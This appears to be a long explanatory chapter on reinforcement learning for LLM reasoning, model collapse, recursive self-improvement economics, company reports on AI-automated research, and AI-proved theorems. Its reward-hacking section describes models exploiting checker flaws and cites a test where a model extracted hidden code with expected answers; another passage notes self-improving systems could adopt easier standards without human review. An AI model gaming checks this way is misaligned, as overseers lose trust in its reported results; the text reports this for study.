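Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify two differences between language and games such as Go. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves, and language models start from a base model rather than from scratch. These differences are connected, because a game of Go played at random still ends with a winner, but random tokens practically never form a proof. A language model therefore has to start with the habits it learned from human text, and these limit what it tries.

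David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems can get past the limits of human data by learning mainly from their own interactions with the world. The rewards could come from measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Exam results are a slower and less exact reward than the outcome of a Go game, which a program can determine from the rules immediately and with almost no computation. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, but exam results arrive after months, depend on much besides the advice a student received, and measure only part of what the student was meant to learn.

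### Whether base models could already do it

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's reasoning strategies as ones the model had developed by itself. Yue and colleagues tested whether base models already had the abilities that reward training seems to add. They gave base models and their reward-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 new problems from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems:

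| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but in 256 attempts it could solve fewer problems than it could before. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, in problems with images, and in models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 when given many attempts. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

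Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were guessing, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a thousand guesses will sometimes include the right one. They removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, then read the chains of thought that reached the right answer on the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one correct chain for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The results were similar for programming, where it is hard to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

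An example shows how training can have both effects. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average chance of solving a problem is 15.5% with one attempt and about 96% with 256. If training raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%, the average chance rises to 45% with one attempt but falls to 61% with 256. The training objective is only to raise the average reward, and by that measure the change is a clear improvement.

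By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on chains of thought from R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that reward training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, while training on a stronger model's solutions can teach it new ones.

### Longer training

The training may have been too short. In the 2025 ProRL project, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters much longer reward training and argued that this did expand what it could solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, compared the trained and untrained versions of the resulting models question by question, usually with thousands of attempts at each question.

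On about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the original could not, but failed on 175 that the original could solve. Chance alone would not explain this difference, because it would produce about as many gains as losses if training had no effect. The other models in the main comparison also lost more questions than they gained, though the difference was small for some of the 14-billion-parameter models.

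The total combines tasks with very different results. On difficult problems about colouring the points of a network, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the original, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On another colouring task and two other puzzle types, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On leg-counting puzzles, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the original scored 40%.

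Cai and colleagues found similar variation with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a gain of about 24 points to a loss of 18. In each of three further rounds, they selected 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of each model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and continued with reward training. This raised the share by 9.8 points on average, and the trained models solved 226 of 538 problems that the base models had never solved. Like the model that learned from R1, these models had outside help, so the result does not show that a model can make such gains alone.

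### New combinations of old steps

Other researchers have looked at whether reward training can build new abilities from simpler ones. For *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four systems of calculation so that the problems could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, and the model has to combine forward and backward moves along a line. They trained models with 3 to 12 billion parameters only on problems with a single operation, and tested them on problems with two to five operations.

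After training, the models solved 22.6% of the test problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts at least one time in eight. On the problems they solved this often, their average success rate was about 60%. Wang and colleagues explain this by the way success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps in a row only 0.24% of the time. If training raises its success rate per step to 70%, it completes all five 17% of the time, even though it has never practised a five-step problem.

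This conflicts with Yue and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so Wang and colleagues would usually count the problem as beyond it. In 2,048 attempts, the same model has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and Wu and colleagues would count the problem as one it could already solve. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so nothing it could write is new in the strictest sense. Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts a researcher allows.

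The results also differ because the studies used different problems. If the base model can already solve nearly every problem in a benchmark given enough attempts, training has little left to add. Wang and colleagues chose unfamiliar problems with several steps, where improving at single steps helps most. They too found losses, with the Llama and Gemma models becoming worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

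The multiplication of success rates across steps matters more when the loop repeats. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, only about one in 21,000 groups of eight attempts at a ten-step problem would contain a right answer, which is too few to train on. At 70% per step, about one group in five would. Training on short problems can therefore make longer ones solvable often enough to use in the next round, much as each version of AlphaZero provided an opponent for the next. This could continue only while single steps kept improving and someone supplied problems of suitable length.

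Evidence on whether models learn to combine skills is mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models on the game Countdown, where players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 to make 26 (3 × 7 + 5). After reward training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes, though some shapes remained difficult. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored over 69% on each, yet in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both.

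Models seem to benefit from training on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one was needed to solve the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improved performance on combined tasks.

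None of these experiments required an entirely new method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked for one in models when they knew which methods each had been taught. The problems used arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by undoing the operations from the end. The researchers taught one model to reason forwards, another backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right.

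All three models then received reward training on longer problems. The forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, because neither discovered the other method. The third model learned which method suited which problem and reached at least 95%. It improved mostly by choosing better between methods it already had, and partly by carrying them out more accurately. *OMEGA* also reports accuracy near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy.

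These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them trained far less than R1-Zero, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems. In one extreme case, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model failed before training and solved after it. When allowed 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29. Short training had mainly taught it to format its answers properly, and longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

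Even if the base model set the limit, a trained model could still surpass human specialists, because a new combination of published ideas can go beyond their work, as Claude's bound on the zeta zeros did. Reliability also matters to anyone without a checker to pick out the one right answer among 2,048.

### Improvement without an outside checker

A model can sometimes act as its own checker because it judges answers better than it produces them. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. One way to measure it is to see how much accuracy rises when the model selects among its own answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and when it reviews its answers it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 64% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would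 stay at 40% and the gap would be zero.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Checking a completed sudoku can be much easier than solving it, but to check a half-remembered date, a model needs the same memory it used to produce the date.

Developers can train a model on the answers it accepts, so that it gives such answers on the first attempt. Audrey Huang and colleagues named this "sharpening" in 2024. It uses the model's ability to judge answers to improve its ability to produce them, and it needs no new information about the world. R1-Zero's scores suggest how large the gain can be, since a vote among its answers beat a single answer by almost nine percentage points. In principle, training it to give the winning answer on the first attempt could capture much of that difference without anyone supplying the solutions.

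Another group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, compared several rewards that need no correct answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on past AIME problems and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 64.5% |
| Agreement with the majority of the model's answers | 71.1% |
| Lower uncertainty about the answer | 71.5% |
| Structure of the reasoning | 72.2% |
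| Correct answers | 71.7% |

The structure reward doesn't depend on the answer. A program groups similar sentences in a chain of thought, links groups wherever the model moves from one to another, and gives a higher score if the groups form tight clusters with short paths between them. Surprisingly, this works as well as checking the answers. The most likely explanation is that training on these problems mainly brought out abilities Qwen3-4B already had, so almost any sensible reward would work. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that even noisy or spurious rewards can improve a model's scores. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could keep improving for long without correct answers.

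Such training stops helping when a model judges answers no more accurately than it produces them, and it can make systematic errors worse. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, rewarding it for agreeing with its majority answer will push it towards always being wrong.

### Problems that the model sets itself

A model can also write its own problems. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a single model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. It might write a program that doubles a number and adds 3, with the puzzle being to find what the program returns for 5, or which input makes it return 13. Running the program shows whether an answer is right. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. For other puzzles, the reward is larger the less often it succeeds.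 This keeps the puzzles near the limit of its ability, much as self-play gives AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength.

Nobody has to supply the puzzles, but the model still depends on outside software to run the programs and check its answers. R-Zero, a successor, instead treats the majority vote among the model's answers as the solution. This extends the method to problems that no program can check, but the vote is least reliable on the hardest problems, which are the ones such a system selects. The puzzles may also drift towards whatever is easy to generate. A model could become very good at predicting what small, odd programs do without learning anything that mathematicians or engineers need.

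### Model collapse

Training on generated text without checking it can make a model worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this effect in 2024 and called it model collapse. When each model in a series learns only from text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first, and the output eventually becomes repetitive or meaningless.

Rare material disappears because of sampling. Suppose one in a thousand solutions in the original data uses an unusual method, and a model writes a thousand solutions for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses that method. If so, the successor will have no examples of it, and neither will any later model. Mistakes can also accumulate, since each model learns from its predecessor's errors as if they were correct.

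Later researchers found that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original human data and adding generated text to it instead of replacing it. Fresh observations also help, and a checker can remove generated errors before training. But a checker that tests only whether an answer is right does nothing to preserve variety. If a thousand accepted proofs all use the same method, a model trained on them may lose the others. This may partly explain why reward-trained models solve fewer problems when given many attempts. Keeping the model close to its starting point may not prevent this. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the base model, accuracy in one attempt stayed about the same, but the share of problems solved within 128 attempts fell considerably.

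### Reward hacking

Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts, which is not always what the developers wanted. A model that learns to produce accepted but unwanted answers is said to be reward hacking. For instance, if the checker tests a sorting program on only three lists, the model might learn to write a program that recognises those lists and prints the right results.

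Hacking can be a greater danger in training than in search. If one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the checker by luck, a search gets one bad answer in a thousand. In training, if the other seven answers in a group of eight fail without exploiting the flaw, the one that exploits it gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct solution would. The trick becomes more common, more groups then contain it, and within a few hundred steps it may be the model's usual method. Scores on the checker keep rising throughout, so developers have to look for the problem in other ways, such as reading the answers or running tests they left out of training. Such habits could also carry over to other tasks. In one of METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code containing the expected answer, behavior that a faulty checker would have rewarded.

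Learned judges are easier to exploit than fixed rules. DeepSeek did not use them for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. To train R1 on general requests, where no rule can score the answers, it used a judge that had learned which responses people prefer, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead R1 to exploit the judge.

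DeepSeek expects machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate effectively. It considers reliable rewards hard to construct for tasks such as writing, where it relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of reward training.

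## AI systems that improve AI systems

People designed every training method described so far. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, chose R1-Zero's rewards and training problems. If AI systems took over this work, they might find better methods than people have, then use them to build systems that find even better ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

### Good's argument

In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio, 2026).

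The first step of Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but the explosion does not. Suppose the first such machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that one designs a successor 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. There would also be no explosion if every gain were 10% but each took twice as long as the last. So the argument needs another premise, that each gain makes the next one easy enough to sustain an explosion.

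Good also started from a machine that already surpassed everyone, whereas today's systems do only part of the research. People therefore disagree about when the process begins. METR (2026) notes that some use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for systems that need no people. The process has already begun by the first definition, since AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models that it runs on, but not by the last, since people still do part of the research.

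### A model of the feedback

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation to find out when Good's premise would hold. If $A$ is the quality of AI software and $L$ is the amount of research effort, the proportional growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{L^x}{A^y}$$

The exponent $x$ describes how much adding researchers helps. At $x = 1$, twice as much effort makes progress twice as fast, and at lower values researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent $y$ describes how much harder improvements get as the easy ones run out. At $y = 1$, doubling software quality halves the growth rate the same effort achieves.

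While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to maintain its growth rate. Under full automation, the AI systems are the researchers, so better software also means more research effort. If $L = kA$ for some constant $k$, the growth rate becomes

$$k^x A^{x-y}$$

Progress speeds up if $x$ is greater than $y$, continues at the same rate if they are equal, and slows down if $x$ is smaller. Economists usually report the ratio $r = x/y$, so the threshold is $r = 1$.

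Chan and colleagues average estimates for three areas of AI research and get $x = 1.40$ and $y = 1.01$. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long training efficiency currently takes to double. The table compares the result with two other cases, in which $x$ equals $y$ or falls short of it by the same amount.

| $x - y$ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
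|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| −0.39 | 4.5 months | 13 months | 3.3 years | 12.6 years |

In the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months as at the start. The doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many doublings would take no more than 19 months, so the model predicts infinitely good software by then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible. Some problems have to be solved one after another, chips run at a limited speed, and $r$ must eventually fall below 1. Economists have also tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

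The estimates of $r$ come from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with progress that slows down. An earlier estimate by Erdil and colleagues, which *GATE* (2025) uses in its model of AI automation, was about 1.25.

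All such estimates depend on rough measurements. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in an area. If some of the progress they attributed to researchers came from the rapid growth in computing power over the same years, the true $r$ is lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out gains from reward training and better tools, and including them would raise $r$.

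It is also unclear what $A$ measures. If researchers halve the computing power a system needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, but no copy reasons any better. In Bostrom's terms, this adds to collective superintelligence, not quality superintelligence. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. They estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. If expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's, that would be equivalent to roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Whether these systems could find what the best human researchers miss depends on how well each one reasons and how well they divide up the work.

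### Compute and other bottlenecks

This model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Suppose a company's AI systems do the work of ten times as many researchers, but its supply of chips stays the same. The extra researchers might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. But if the important experiments can't be made smaller, most of the extra researchers will wait for chips.

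*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In the baseline model, labor could replace computing power fairly easily. In a second model, where experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the elasticity was close to zero, meaning that more labor would achieve almost nothing without more computing power.

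More efficient algorithms may not solve the problem, because if a new method halves the cost of training, companies may use the savings to train a model that would previously have cost twice as much, and realistic experiments would have to grow with it. But researchers can already predict the loss of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at such predictions. The main question is how many discoveries made on small models hold for large ones. The transformer is a discouraging example because its advantage over earlier designs is large with a lot of computing power but relatively small with little.

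Some research also takes a fixed amount of time. A large training run can last three months or more, so even if all the other work took no time, a company that trained one model after another could complete only about four a year. It could avoid this limit by repeatedly training the same model further, though nobody knows how much the model would improve.

Tasks that AI systems cannot do are another possible bottleneck. If they speed up a fraction $f$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole speeds up by

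$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs that run partly in parallel, the part of the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI speeds up 80% of the work fiftyfold, the whole takes 0.2 + 0.8/50 = 0.216 of the original time, a speed-up of about 4.6. Doing the 80% instantly would raise this only to 5, because the other 20% would still take as long as before. If AI systems learned to do half of that 20% with the same fiftyfold speed-up, the overall speed-up would rise to about 8.5. The limit therefore holds only while the same tasks still need people. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks.

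### What improves, and who checks it

Researchers use "self-improvement" for anything from a model that corrects a draft to one that designs its successor. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves:

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or tools during use | An agent rewrites its own instructions after a failure | 393 |
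| The model's parameters | A model trains on its own accepted solutions | 340 |
| The evaluator | A model learns to judge each step of a proof | 318 |
| The research process | Agents design and run experiments on training methods | 139 |

The other 60 papers are about theory, limits and safety. The counts depend partly on the search terms Chen and colleagues used, and AI companies publish little about their most advanced work.

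They also asked who or what confirms that a change is an improvement. A person may review every change, or an automatic signal may determine which changes are kept while people audit the results. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, tests and adopts changes without human review. Nearly all the papers use the second approach, with a fixed standard, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" for systems that can also change the standard. Such a system could correct a bad standard, but it could also raise its score by adopting an easier one.

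Of the published systems Chen and colleagues found, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a closed loop. It ran four rounds of further training on a model with 30 billion parameters. Over several weeks, with no human involvement, it chose the data and settings, launched the runs and decided which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000. At one point its internal test scores were reaching record highs while its results on an outside measure stayed the same. The system detected this mismatch, which it could do only because it had the outside measure, and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. People had also chosen the goal and the range of methods it could try.

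Chen and colleagues conclude that improvement has been strongest where checking is most reliable. In research, a program can time code, but it can less easily judge whether a proposed project is sound. One benchmark in their survey, SoundnessBench, has 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and all twelve leading models tested on it tended to be too optimistic. Deciding which questions to ask is even harder to measure, and they found no benchmark for noticing that a question is no longer worth answering. Poincaré thought logic could not supply a similar kind of judgment, the choice of which route to take.

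### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The most detailed data on automated AI research come from companies that have an interest in the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company's staff added to its main codebase in May, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it used to take 40% of their time and became eight times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the whole job would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

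In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and gives a guess of about fivefold instead.

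This seemingly huge disagreement may come down to a modest difference in assumptions. By Amdahl's law, a fortyfold gain doubles the overall pace if human labor accounts for 51% of research time, and a fivefold gain does so if human labor accounts for 63%. Nobody outside the companies has good enough data to tell these percentages apart.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test of how much it can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training code, which has usually been optimized already. But the comparison with people is fair for this kind of task, in which someone else has set the goal and a program can measure the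 result.

Anthropic also tested models' judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Mythos Preview's idea over the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

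The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If these rates held in general, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers on most decisions only if they chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The test shows that models are improving and might be useful as a second opinion, but it doesn't show that they have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

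Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It argues that this may not slow progress much, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Code review has already become a bottleneck at the company because people have trouble keeping up with faster coding. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic report in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

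OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff, though this figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

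OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures.

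*Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, an outside group, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much less confidence.

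That seems to conflict with Anthropic's risk report from August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company did not yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. But METR compared the current pace with an earlier one. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without that contribution, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI also helped somewhat in the earlier period, which would make its total effect larger.

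The assessment isn't fully independent. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned it and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence, on the grounds that competitors might copy its methods. Anthropic was also about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

### Open-ended research

Most tests of automated AI research give agents a score to improve, as Anthropic did when its agents searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results like conference submissions. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months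 on the same questions.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble those it learned from. Claude worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs and more money for experiments. It could also delegate work to copies of itself and request reviews from other AI systems.

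The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the surrounding software. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the coauthors who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on this part. Their early ideas also resembled the original authors' first approaches. Yet the graders rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

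1. The agents misjudged what a good paper requires. They tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings.
2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. The AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human graders, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
3. They did not start again when an approach failed. One agent ruled out six detection methods within fourteen hours and spent most of its remaining time arguing that no such method could work.
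4. They managed their resources badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
5. They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to disqualify them.

The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and the result doesn't show that models can recognise good research before they can produce it. If they can, developers could use their reviews as a reward in training.

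Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent did find a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team disclosed this and published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check their interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research, and developers have since released better models. The original authors had months, while the agents had six days, but more time would probably not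 have helped agents that stopped exploring after a few hours.

The results fit the companies' data fairly well. Agents can outperform people when someone has chosen the question and a program can score the answer, but they do badly when they have to decide what would count as an answer. How much this limits self-improvement depends on how much AI progress comes from open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from repeated small fixes, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up a lot.

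### Why experts disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought together experts with opposing views on automated AI research. In their report on the workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works:

- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the research, and each gain helps to remove the next obstacle.
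- In a fizzle, AI also does a growing share, but the improvements get harder too quickly and progress levels off. This corresponds to $r$ below 1.
- Under Amdahl's law, some tasks resist automation and limit the overall pace.
- In an "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

New evidence may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed poor software that they expected developers to improve soon. When models automate more tasks, people who expect fast progress see the start of an intelligence explosion, while sceptics reply that those tasks were easy to specify and check. Sceptics could also say that the judgment models lacked in the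 shadow evaluations will be hard to automate, and optimists could say that the models tested were already out of date.

Toner and colleagues suggest several measurements that would be harder to explain away. One is how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed loss. If that amount fell faster as AI did more of the research, while the number of people and chips stayed the same, it would be direct evidence of feedback. They also suggest recording how much computing power companies give to AI-designed experiments, and whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work, which would support the "expanding pie" view. Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials to measure how well labor can replace chips.

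Companies have most of these data and release only some. Even full disclosure might come too late to serve as a warning. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering up through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting direction. They warn that there may be little evidence of progress on the top rungs until shortly before full automation.

### Forecasts

Some forecasters expect automated AI research very soon. In response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. According to *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability of recursive self-improvement by the end of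 2028 at 60%.

Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend in METR's time horizons and find that AI systems would complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. Their forecast assumes that progress on tasks a program can score will carry over to research that needs judgment. The shadow evaluations give some reason to doubt this. METR's note, written by economists, gives no date. It lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

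These forecasts describe different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but describes it as working under human supervision. The company could meet that goal while people still choose the problems and judge the results.

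## Theorems proved by AI and what each mechanism contributed

AI systems have already solved mathematical problems that the best specialists had failed to solve. Between August and November 2026, they settled several famous problems, including one open since 1859. Human help ranged from none to months of expert guidance.

### The search behind the zeta bound

Claude's bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is the best documented of these results. Claude described the search in an appendix to *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), and Anthropic released detailed transcripts.

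Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that some fixed share of the zeros lie on the critical line, the vertical line where Riemann expected all of them to be. Norman Levinson raised the share to one third in 1974, and others refined his method until it passed five twelfths in 2020, the 41.6% record. Hugh Montgomery started a different line of work in 1973 by comparing a sum over zeros with a sum over prime numbers, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis to interpret the zeros. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh later showed explicitly that the prime side doesn't need this assumption. Goldston and Suriajaya then asked in print what would follow if the rest of the proof didn't need it either, so the question and most of the tools were available in their papers.

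Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attack the hypothesis itself and did not point it to any of this. After 650 ideas had failed, he told it to try again and take "a big leap of faith". Claude replied that the remaining ideas were known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, finite numerical checks or near-tautologies, and that confidence would not turn them into a proof. When he pressed, it agreed to search broadly, on the understanding that it would report honestly whatever survived.

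Claude started 23 agents on different approaches. Each had to write out its reasoning, name the first step it could not justify, and test its idea on functions that resemble the zeta function but are known to violate the corresponding hypothesis. The test is an easy way to catch mistakes, because an argument that would also prove the hypothesis for one of those functions must be wrong. Most of the agents soon reported why their approach could not work.

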